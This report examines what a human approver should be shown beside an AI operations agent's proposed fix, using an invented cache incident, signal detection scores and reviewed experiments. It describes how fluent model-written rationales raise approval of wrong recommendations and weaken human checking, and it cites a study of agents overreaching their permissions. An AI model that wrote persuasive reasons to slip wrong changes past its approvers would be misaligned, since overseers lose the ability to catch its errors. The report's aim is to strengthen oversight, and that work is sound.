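# What an AI agent's proposed infrastructure fix should show the person who approves it

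## The approver's decision and how to score it

An AI operations agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that investigates faults in computer systems and works out repairs. It takes over part of the work of on-call engineers, who respond to automatic alarms day and night. The agent reads the system's telemetry (the measurements, logs and traces that the system records about itself), diagnoses the fault and chooses a change that should fix it. It often needs permission to make the change. In that case, it sends a proposal, which consists of one specific change and everything shown with it on the screen, to an approver, usually the on-call engineer, who accepts or refuses it.

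Deciding what to show beside a proposed change requires first defining a good approval decision. A higher or lower approval rate is not better in itself. The methods for scoring the decision come mostly from research on people who take advice from AI in medicine, screening and other fields, and they apply to engineers with some adjustments.

### From alert to proposal

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes what happens in Google's systems when an alert fires. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running.) Agents with read-only access to production systems spend about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies, then attach their findings to the alert. Another system gives the engineer a single credible lead on the cause, with steps for checking it. The agent that proposes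 repairs, called AI Operator, forms and tests hypotheses, settles on a root cause and selects a mitigation. Google grades autonomy from Level 0, where humans do everything, to Level 4, where automation does. At Level 2, the agent can carry out a change only after a human explicitly approves it. AI Operator works at Level 2 for critical operations and acts without prior approval in minor incidents.

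The case for keeping a human approver rests on the harm that errors can do. A mistake in production reaches live users at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that an agent's speed and scale can make the blast radius (everything a change could affect) larger than a human operator's, and quicker to spread. An automatic reaction to an anomaly may also set off cascading failures. Risk also depends on timing, since taking one group of servers out of the traffic rotation may be harmless on a quiet afternoon but dangerous at a regional peak. And sometimes the diagnosis is wrong. In one run that Papapanagiotou and colleagues illustrate, AI Operator misidentified the root cause and failed to fix the fault.

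When Google's safety gateway detects a raised risk score or an abnormal production state, it sends a human a change that the agent would otherwise have made alone. Approvers would then tend to see the doubtful proposals, so the agent's overall success rate may be higher than its success rate on those proposals.

### The cache incident

This report uses an invented incident as its example from here on. At 14:02 an online shop releases a new version of its checkout software, which contains a slow database query. At 14:10 checkout slows and an alert fires. The agent wrongly diagnoses a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, in the shop's cache. The cache is a group of 12 machines, or nodes, that store copies of often-used data to reduce requests to the database. The agent proposes restarting the cache three nodes at a time. The right fix is to roll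 back the release, which would return checkout to the version that ran before 14:02.

The proposal isn't a silly one. A healthy cache fills its memory by design, which can look like a leak, and restarting does relieve many real leaks for a while. Here it would leave the slow query where it is. It would probably also do damage, because each batch takes away a quarter of the cache, restarted nodes usually come back empty, and the requests they would have answered fall on a database that is already struggling. (The rollback is right by stipulation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that in a fast-moving codebase a rollback can strip out bug fixes and security patches that went in meanwhile, so a real one would need checking as well.)

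At 14:12, for example, the engineer knows that checkout is slow, when the alert fired, which machines the proposal would restart, and anything else on the screen. The engineer may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that the checkout team was nervous about today's release, and can look at dashboards if there are a few minutes to spare. But the engineer cannot know whether the diagnosis is true or how the system would behave under the option not taken. Even afterwards, the record can be misleading, because traffic may ease by itself during the restart and people will credit the restart for the improvement.

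*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver has to do while trying to get their own work done: give permission, assess whether the agent chose accurately, judge whether its steps are safe, and foresee the consequences. People who face one prompt after another also develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve.

### Four outcomes

A proposal is right if carrying it out would fix the fault without unacceptable harm, and wrong otherwise. This depends on the system, not on what was reasonable to believe at 14:12. An engineer who approves the restart on persuasive evidence may be blameless, but the approval is still wrong. A restart that changed nothing would also be wrong, since the fault would remain. Detail matters too. When Google evaluates its agent, it counts a mitigation as correct only if its exact parameters match the verified answer,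 down to the specific program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll back does not pass.

| | The approver approves | The approver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right proposal** (roll back the 14:02 release) | Right approval: the fault ends | Wrong rejection: the outage goes on |
| **Wrong proposal** (restart the cache) | Wrong approval: the fault stays, and new harm may follow | Right rejection: no new harm, but the fault still needs a fix |

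*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four cells, which it calls correct and wrong adherence and correct and wrong overriding. Its mathematics covers decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, where overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right decision. In an outage, an engineer who rejects the restart has avoided a mistake, but checkout is still slow and somebody still has to find the bad release. The scores that follow therefore measure only whether the yes or no was correct, and recovery time has to be measured separately.

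Two proportions summarise the table. The right approval rate is the share of right proposals that the approver approves, and the wrong approval rate is the share of wrong proposals they approve.

### Discrimination and readiness to approve

An approver might let through many wrong proposals because they look like right ones, or because the approver says yes to nearly everything. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of how observers tell a faint signal from noise, provides a way to do this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

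The theory assumes that every proposal leaves the approver with some impression of how sound it is. Right proposals seem sounder on average, but a well-written wrong proposal can seem sounder than a clumsy right one. The approver says yes whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong proposals, in units of the spread within each group. When d′ is zero, the approver cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones. Readiness to approve, written c for "criterion", is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the approver says yes easily and positive when the approver is reluctant.

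Nobody can observe the impressions, but the two approval rates are enough to estimate both quantities:

d′ = z(right approval rate) − z(wrong approval rate)

c = −½ × [z(right approval rate) + z(wrong approval rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The same change in proportion changes z more near the extremes than in the middle, so moving from 95% to 98% changes z much more than moving from 50% to 53%.

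These formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong proposals are equally spread out, which may not be true for engineers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when language models decide to act. They warn that a criterion (c) estimated from plain right-or-wrong labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. A designer comparing two proposal formats should therefore test them on the same proposals, or on sets with the same mix.

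### A hundred proposals, two formats

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and a team tries two ways of presenting them.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals approved (of 80) | 72 | 77 |
| Wrong proposals approved (of 20) | 8 | 13 |
| Share of all proposals approved | 80% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 84% |
| Right approval rate | 90% | 96.25% |
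| Wrong approval rate | 40% | 65% |
| Discrimination, d′ | about 1.53 | about 1.40 |
| Readiness to approve, c | about −0.51 | about −1.08 |
| Cost if a wrong approval costs 10 and a wrong rejection 1 | 88 | 133 |

The approver makes 84 correct decisions under either format: 72 approvals and 12 rejections under format A, and 77 approvals and 7 rejections under format B. For format A, d′ is z(90%) − z(40%), or about 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53.

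Format B's d′ is slightly lower than format A's, but the large change is in c. An approver with format A's d′ and format B's c would have a wrong approval rate of about 62%, against the 65% in the table, so almost all of the extra wrong approvals come from a greater readiness to approve. In a real trial of this size, the fall in d′ could easily be chance, because with only 20 wrong proposals per format the standard error of the difference would be around 0.5.

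The approval rate is no better a guide than accuracy. With Format A, the approver approves 80 of 100 proposals, the same number as are right, but 8 of those approved are wrong. Someone could also approve 80 by choosing all the right ones, or by choosing 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones.

Both formats lead to 16 wrong decisions, but format A leads to 8 wrong approvals and 8 wrong rejections, while format B leads to 13 and 3. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, format A's penalty is 80 + 8 = 88 and format B's is 130 + 3 = 133. The ratio of ten is invented, but format A has the lower penalty whenever a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection. The ratio does affect whether either format is better than refusing every proposal. An approver who refused all 100 would make 80 wrong rejections, for a penalty of 80, which is lower than format A's 88. Format A is better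 than blanket refusal only if the ratio is below nine, and format B only if it is below about six. The real ratio varies with the service and the change, and it also determines how sure an approver should be before saying yes.

So neither overall accuracy nor the approval rate is enough to judge a format. A team needs separate rates for right and wrong approvals, and at least a rough estimate of how much harm each kind of error does.

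### Reliance and decision quality come apart

Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI's accuracy is known, the rate at which a person follows its recommendations determines only a range for the final accuracy. Where the final accuracy falls in that range depends on which recommendations the person follows. If an agent is right 80% of the time and the approver approves 80% of its proposals, final accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

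The same final accuracy can also come from very different behaviour. In the paper's hypothetical example, people who cannot tell good advice from bad follow half of it and reach 50% accuracy. Two kinds of explanation each raise that to 60%, but people follow 30% of the recommendations with the first and 90% with the second. If the AI is right 70% of the time, as in the paper's running example, then out of 100 recommendations the first group approves 30 right ones and no wrong ones, while the second approves 60 right ones and all 30 wrong ones. The explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy, but in operations the second would have put 30 bad changes into production.

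Real data can look much like this. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan in which an AI with about 67% accuracy advised people on a prediction task. Participants given static explanations were 61.5% accurate, below the AI alone. Dividing the published shares shows that they followed about 85% of the right advice (the right approval rate) and about 87% of the wrong advice (the wrong approval rate). A team can also beat its AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that people who cannot distinguish right from wrong advice, and who follow 95 of 100 recommendations from an AI that is right 60% of the time, will do so about 31% of the time.

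They also propose an index of reliance quality, which scores a team's accuracy on a scale from the worst to the best possible at its approval rate. For the invented formats, the index is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which reverses their order under d′. Format B's approver rejects ten proposals and is right about seven, whereas format A's rejects twenty and is right about twelve. Both calculations are correct but measure different things. For a change that can take down a shop, the number of wrong approvals matters more than the share of rejections that were right.

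Experiments suggest that the way a system presents advice can change readiness without changing discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between designs. But participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those without AI (c was 0.19 lower), and those who also saw an explanation needed even less (0.34 lower). Task knowledge improved discrimination but had no effect on the threshold. This is a weak reason not to assume that experience protects an on-call engineer, since the participants were lay people solving word puzzles.

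*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, which is poor discrimination, and a c of about +0.6, which indicates reluctance to switch. That reluctance may not carry over to engineers approving an agent's fix, because the people in these datasets had already committed to an answer, while an engineer often reads the agent's diagnosis before forming one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that people agree with an AI more readily when its decision comes first. For anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard, the poor discrimination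 is more worrying than the reluctance.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides evidence closer to this case because it covers the approval of an agent's actions. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them (40.3%), so the 40% invented for Format A is plausible. But the rate of wrong approvals alone does not show how well an approver discriminates between overreaching and legitimate actions. An approver who accepts 95% of legitimate actions and one who accepts 40% of all actions could both have the same rate of wrong approvals.

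### Over-reliance, and why ratings do not measure it

Over-reliance means following an AI recommendation when it is wrong. For an approver, that means approving a wrong proposal, and the wrong approval rate measures how often it happens. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use this definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, and call the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues instead use "over-reliance" to mean following more recommendations in total than the AI gets right. By their definition, format B's approver over-relies, with 90 approvals for 80 right proposals, and format A's does not, despite eight wrong approvals. The first definition is safer for production changes because it counts each wrong approval, and someone has to clean up after those eight even when the total is correct.

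Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed count only cases where the person first gave a different answer from the AI's. That isolates the AI's influence, which is useful for research on persuasion, but it leaves out too much for judging a proposal format. If an engineer wrongly suspects the cache before reading the proposal, and the agent has made the same mistake, the engineer's approval of the restart is not counted because the agent did not lead the engineer astray. The restart still goes ahead, though, and a good format should have helped the engineer notice the mistake.

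The score should be based on what approvers do rather than on whether they say they trust the agent and like the format, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes trust as willingness or intent to rely, and adds that over-reliance can also come from plain error or from a wish to escape responsibility for the outcome. An engineer at 14:12 may approve the restart without trusting the agent, because the outage is getting longer and they want to do something about it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI systems even though they doubted the systems' competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics.

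*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings are still worth collecting. In the same experiments they mostly moved with behaviour, and where the two differed, ratings were usually more sensitive to the quality of the adviser. People had often noticed that the advice was poor but followed it anyway. A low trust score may therefore be an early sign of a bad agent, but it does not show that approvers are refusing the bad proposals.

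Satisfaction is probably an even worse guide. Format B's approver sees 77 fixes work, compared with 72 for format A's, and spends less of the night looking for alternatives after a rejection, so approvers could easily prefer format B in a survey. Measures of speed also omit wrong approvals. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's AI-generated hypotheses cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, which is a real gain for people in an outage but doesn't show how many approvals were wrong. Counting wrong approvals requires proposals whose correctness someone has established independently of both the agent and the approver.

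## How explanations raise approval of wrong recommendations

A language model can write reasons for a change as easily as it can choose one. The agent might support its 14:12 proposal to restart the cache by writing that memory use on all 12 nodes has climbed since the morning, which is consistent with a leak, and that restarting three nodes at a time will free the memory with little disruption. This is a narrative explanation, meaning prose that gives reasons for a recommendation. The agent writes one by default, so the designer first has to decide whether the approver should see it.

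A helpful explanation would make right proposals look sounder and wrong ones weaker, so the approver would be better at telling them apart (a higher d′). An explanation that made every proposal look sounder would only make the approver more willing to approve (a lower c), so they would approve wrong proposals more often as well as right ones.

Research on older kinds of explanation gave little reason to expect that explanations would help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations made of rules or lists of influential features often failed to improve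 decisions beyond what people achieved with the AI's prediction alone. The paper also describes work by Martens and colleagues, in which general users found narrative versions of explanations more convincing than the originals in at least 90% of cases. Some of the narratives also helped users understand the model's reasoning, but this did not change whether they agreed with its decisions.

### More agreement without better decisions

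Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested narrative explanations on real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social-impact ventures. Its staff reject roughly half of all entries before outside judges see the rest. The researchers drew 48 entries at random from the 531 in a 2024 health equity challenge. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 recommend advancing or rejecting each one, and it recommended advancing 20. The 228 screeners were 72 people the researchers counted as experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. For each entry, they saw a timer count down from two and a half minutes.

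Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, GPT-4's bare recommendations, or the same recommendations with a written rationale. Screeners without AI made the same choice as GPT-4 54% of the time. That rose to 73% with bare recommendations and 75% with the rationale. The small difference between the last two figures is an average over recommendations that people treated very differently:

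| What GPT-4 recommended | Agreement without AI | With bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject it on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject it on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale had no detectable effect on agreement when GPT-4 recommended advancing an entry, or when it rejected one on a ground that people could check, such as the lack of a prototype. When the ground for rejection was subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, the rationale raised agreement by between 11 and 12 percentage points (p = 0.006; a gap this large would turn up about six times in a thousand if the rationale had no effect). The effect was similar for experts and students.

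The extra agreement did not lead to better choices. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports on all 3,002 decisions. Screeners did better with AI than without it, but no better with the rationale than with the bare recommendation. In the 2026 version, as described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), bare recommendations improved decision quality but recommendations with narratives did not. Screeners who read narratives rejected substantially more of the entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The researchers conclude that narratives suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly refuses flawed advice.

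If following GPT-4 counts as approval, fewer productive overrides mean a higher wrong approval rate. But the screeners may have become worse at telling good advice from bad, or just readier to follow it. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the 2026 version by the technology vendor Okoone, adds that narratives also led screeners to advance fewer of the entries that the panel would have rejected. A greater readiness to reject entries would explain why screeners wrongly rejected more entries and wrongly advanced fewer. But the narratives also cancelled the improvement that bare recommendations had brought, which hints that screeners became somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad as well. Distinguishing the two effects would require the rates at which screeners followed right and wrong recommendations in each condition, and the summaries give only the direction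 of the changes.

The only standard of correctness at MIT Solve was expert opinion, but Marusich and colleagues used questions with recorded answers. They recruited 320 people online, and each made 20 judgments, either about whether a person earned more than a certain income or about whether a student passed a course. For each judgment, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of them saw only this, and the rest also read an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

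Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups (p = 0.44), but reliance, the share of predictions that people followed, did (p = 0.03). Only the neutral explanation clearly increased reliance over the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise as the text became more persuasive. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive text, which also slowed people down. Telling an agent to write soberly may therefore not solve the problem, because people followed predictions most often when the explanation was neutral.

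The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who read explanations followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

An equal rise in both rates does not prove that discrimination fell, either. Someone who follows 85% of right predictions and 60% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 0.78. Adding five points to both rates increases d′ to about 0.90, because the function z is steeper near 0% and 100%. The flat accuracy, however, suggests that d′ fell. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people rely on it more, accuracy stays level only if the rate of following wrong predictions rises by more than twice as many points as the rate of following right ones. For example, accuracy would stay level if the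 rates rose from 85% to 88% for right predictions and from 60% to 67% for wrong ones, and d′ would fall slightly, to about 0.74. But a test that finds no significant change in accuracy cannot rule out a small gain or loss. The experiment therefore shows that readers relied more on the AI, but not whether d′ rose or fell.

Cohen, Kraus and colleagues found a larger gap in experiments that SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes. Participants caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they read a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In a revision of August 2026, the researchers kept the figures but dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences in error-catching among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically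 significant (p = 0.055). That comparison alone is not enough to justify a policy. The two percentages also don't measure d′, since they cover only the AI's mistakes.

### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with and without relevant training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here are from the preprint. In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without help from an AI that was right on ten of the 12. All participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by a language model. The table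 shows how their accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation has the best overall score, so a team that measured only accuracy would choose it. It scores highest because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation harmed decisions the most, significantly more than the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

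The rows also show that the more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. A change in readiness to follow the AI would produce this pattern, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. There were only two possible answers, so participants followed the AI if they were right when it was right or wrong when it was wrong. Unaided accuracy was about 70%. If it was the same for images the AI got right and images it got wrong, people followed 78.6% of right predictions and 44.6% of wrong ones when they saw only the prediction, and 83.4% and 51.1% when they also read the written explanation. For all four formats, d′, which measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, comes out between 0.93 and 0.95. Readiness changes much more, with c going from about −0.33 for the prediction alone to −0.50 for the written explanation.

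The assumption about unaided accuracy is weak, because the images that fooled the AI may have been harder or easier for people than the other images. But even if unaided accuracy on those images was as low as 60% or as high as 80%, d′ for the prediction alone and for the written explanation would differ by less than 0.03. So lay participants who read the explanations said yes more often, but they probably didn't get worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

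In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a bare prediction and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Clinicians did best on average with the prediction alone, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the difference was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out.

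Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience due to expertise. This interpretation has some support, because the 320 medical students they gave the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better when they read the written explanations.

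But accuracy is a poor measure of resilience when it starts at 11.5%, because it can fall by at most 11.5 points. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. For someone approving fixes, that switch would count as a wrong approval. The physicians' accuracy therefore can't show how often they followed the AI when it was wrong, and it can't be used to calculate a d′ like the one for lay people.

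The physicians also resisted less when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. The researchers called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI did. Written explanations shown first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, more than any other format.

Another study of skin diagnosis, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations helped specialists. In it, 76 dermatologists worked with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless lesions, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain is small, and balanced accuracy does not show how often the dermatologists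 followed wrong advice, but the result is evidence against a general rule that explanations never help. Unlike the primary care physicians, these dermatologists specialized in the question the AI was answering.

### Why fluent reasons persuade

A language model can give good reasons for a bad recommendation because it need not have used those reasons to reach it. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's verdicts and rationales came from the same process, which generates likely text one piece at a time. The rationale is a plausible story that fits the verdict. If the agent has settled on a memory leak as the cause, its argument will probably read about as well as the one it would have written for the rollback. The reader can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the agent is right from how well the argument reads.

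The individual statements in the story may be true. Xu and colleagues found that their explanations rarely mentioned signs that were not in the photograph, and more often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation described the mole's symmetry, colour and border in terms of the standard criteria for melanoma. Similarly, the cache paragraph would correctly say that memory use has climbed and that the climb is consistent with a leak. It would omit that the climb is equally consistent with a healthy cache filling up.

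Written explanations are also easier to use than other formats. Someone looking at a heat map has to decide what the highlighted region means, and someone looking at similar images has to compare them, but a written explanation connects the observation to the conclusion for the reader. Xu and colleagues suggest that this ease creates an illusion of understanding. They also suggest that an explanation changes what people see, so that an ambiguous border starts to look irregular once a reader has the phrase "irregular border" in mind. Similarly, an engineer who has just read about a memory leak may see one in an ordinary memory graph.

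Some of the detailed results fit this account. Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed more when the narratives were persuasive and when they were consistent across criteria, and they suggest that people treat coherence as a sign of correctness. In the dermatology study, lay people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images when the AI was right, and the gap was more noticeable for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. According to Zewe, lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because these are harder to contradict.

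Such text could raise wrong approvals in two ways, which affect the scores differently. It could make every proposal, right or wrong, look better by about the same amount, which would change c but not d′. The lay dermatology results and those of Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment look like this. Or people could read the explanation instead of checking the proposal, which would lower d′ because they would miss what the check would have told them. The 2026 version of the MIT Solve study favours this second account.

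The evidence that explanations make people stop checking is weaker than the evidence that they make people agree more. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks for most of their screeners. With narratives on screen, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's objective rejections, but not its subjective ones. The researchers suggest that the rationale gave screeners a reason to stop looking. But they didn't assign people to click more or less, and someone who already disagrees with a rejection may click more to find grounds to overturn it.

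### What carries over to an engineer on call

None of these experiments involved engineers approving changes to a running system. The closest comparison depends on which engineer gets the alert. An engineer who runs the shop's cache knows that it fills its memory by design and can check the agent's explanation against that knowledge, as a dermatologist might. An engineer who covers a dozen services overnight and last looked at the cache in the spring has general training but doesn't know this about the cache, and so is closer to the medical students or the primary care physicians, who were not skin specialists. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says that an expert can judge an explanation against existing knowledge, but for a less experienced person the explanation may itself become part of the evidence.

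MIT Solve's staff and reviewers were as susceptible to narratives about subjective rejections as undergraduates were, so an approver's job title does not guarantee protection. The staff and reviewers also worked under a timer, as an on-call engineer effectively does, but every condition had the same timer, so the experiment cannot show that time pressure caused the effect. An approver also normally reads the agent's diagnosis before forming their own, and that order made physicians more deferential.

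Other differences make the MIT Solve result less worrying for operations. The narratives raised agreement when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry, but not when it recommended advancing one. Screeners advanced 78% of the latter entries without any AI, so there was less agreement left to gain. An agent that proposes a fix is recommending action, which is closer to advancing an entry. A diagnosis is also a factual claim, more like the objective criteria than the subjective ones. But the screeners could settle an objective criterion by reading the entry, while an engineer may not be able to settle whether a cache is leaking in two minutes. Until they do, they have to judge the diagnosis by how convincing it sounds.

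Engineers can also check dashboards and logs, whereas participants in the dermatology study had only a photograph. This should help them if they do check. They will also see dozens of proposals from the same agent and learn something about its record. That experience may make them more sceptical of its prose or, if the agent is usually right, less likely to read it closely.

In the dermatology study, lay people given a written explanation followed right advice 4.8 percentage points more often, and wrong advice 6.5 points more often, than those given a bare prediction. Suppose engineers reacted the same way to an agent that made 1,000 proposals, 800 of them right. The explanation would add about 38 right approvals and 13 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does less than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If the agent sent people mainly its doubtful proposals,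 and only 600 of the 1,000 were right, the explanation would add about 29 right approvals and 26 wrong ones. It would then be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did no more harm than a wrong rejection, or only slightly more.

Engineers may well react less strongly than lay people, which would shrink both numbers, but the trade would be a good one only if the ratio between them changed. For changes that can take down a checkout, a wrong approval might easily do ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, so the safer default is to leave the agent's explanation off the approval screen. An explanation would belong there if it made the agent's mistakes easier to notice.

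## Which explanations help the approver check

Most of the explanations in the dermatology and MIT Solve experiments were persuasive, meaning they gave readers reasons to agree with the AI. A persuasive explanation can also be checkable, meaning the reader can use it to find out whether the AI is wrong with less work than solving the problem from scratch. The strongest case for showing explanations to an approver comes from experiments with checkable explanations, in some of which people accepted fewer wrong answers.

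### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice that people make, often without noticing, rather than a fixed flaw in human thinking. Someone who receives AI advice can accept it with almost no effort, or work on the problem, either alone or by checking the AI's answer against its explanation. They weigh the effort of that work against what a right answer is worth to them. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

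This could explain why so many earlier explanations failed. In one experiment, people answered reading-comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and checking the AI's list of ingredients took about as much guesswork as judging the whole meal. The explanations saved no work, so people had no new reason to check the AI's answers.

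An engineer at 14:12 faces the same choice. To check the cache diagnosis without help, the engineer has to open dashboards for the cache, the database and recent releases while checkout is slow. The stakes are a reason to check, but if the proposal is right, every minute of checking prolongs the outage.

### Five maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, because they could make a maze harder without changing anything else. Online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. The main type of explanation highlighted a route from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

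The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the second and third reused groups from earlier ones.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | Maze difficulty, and whether people saw the highlighted route | The route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 (340, of whom 170 were new) | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right…") | People over-relied more with written directions, in both medium and hard mazes |
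| 3 (286, of whom 31 were new) | How obvious the route made the AI's mistake | Over-reliance fell to 0% when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 (114) | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | People over-relied less for the larger bonus |
| 5 (76) | Maze difficulty, or the type of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes, and for highlighted routes over written ones |

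The second study matters most for a designer. The written directions described a route and contained the same mistakes as the highlighting, but people had to trace each turn on the maze to follow them. People who received these directions over-relied about as much as people who received no explanation. So the information needed to catch an error can be on the screen and still have no effect if it takes too much work to use.

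The fifth study measured how much participants valued explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for one that also had an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer over five choices until each person would be roughly indifferent between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

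The 0% in the third study comes from only 15 people, who saw the route that changed colour. Each would have met about three wrong suggestions, because there were half as many mazes as in the easier conditions. The researchers described the study as exploratory and registered no hypotheses in advance. A route that stopped at the wall was not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted route.

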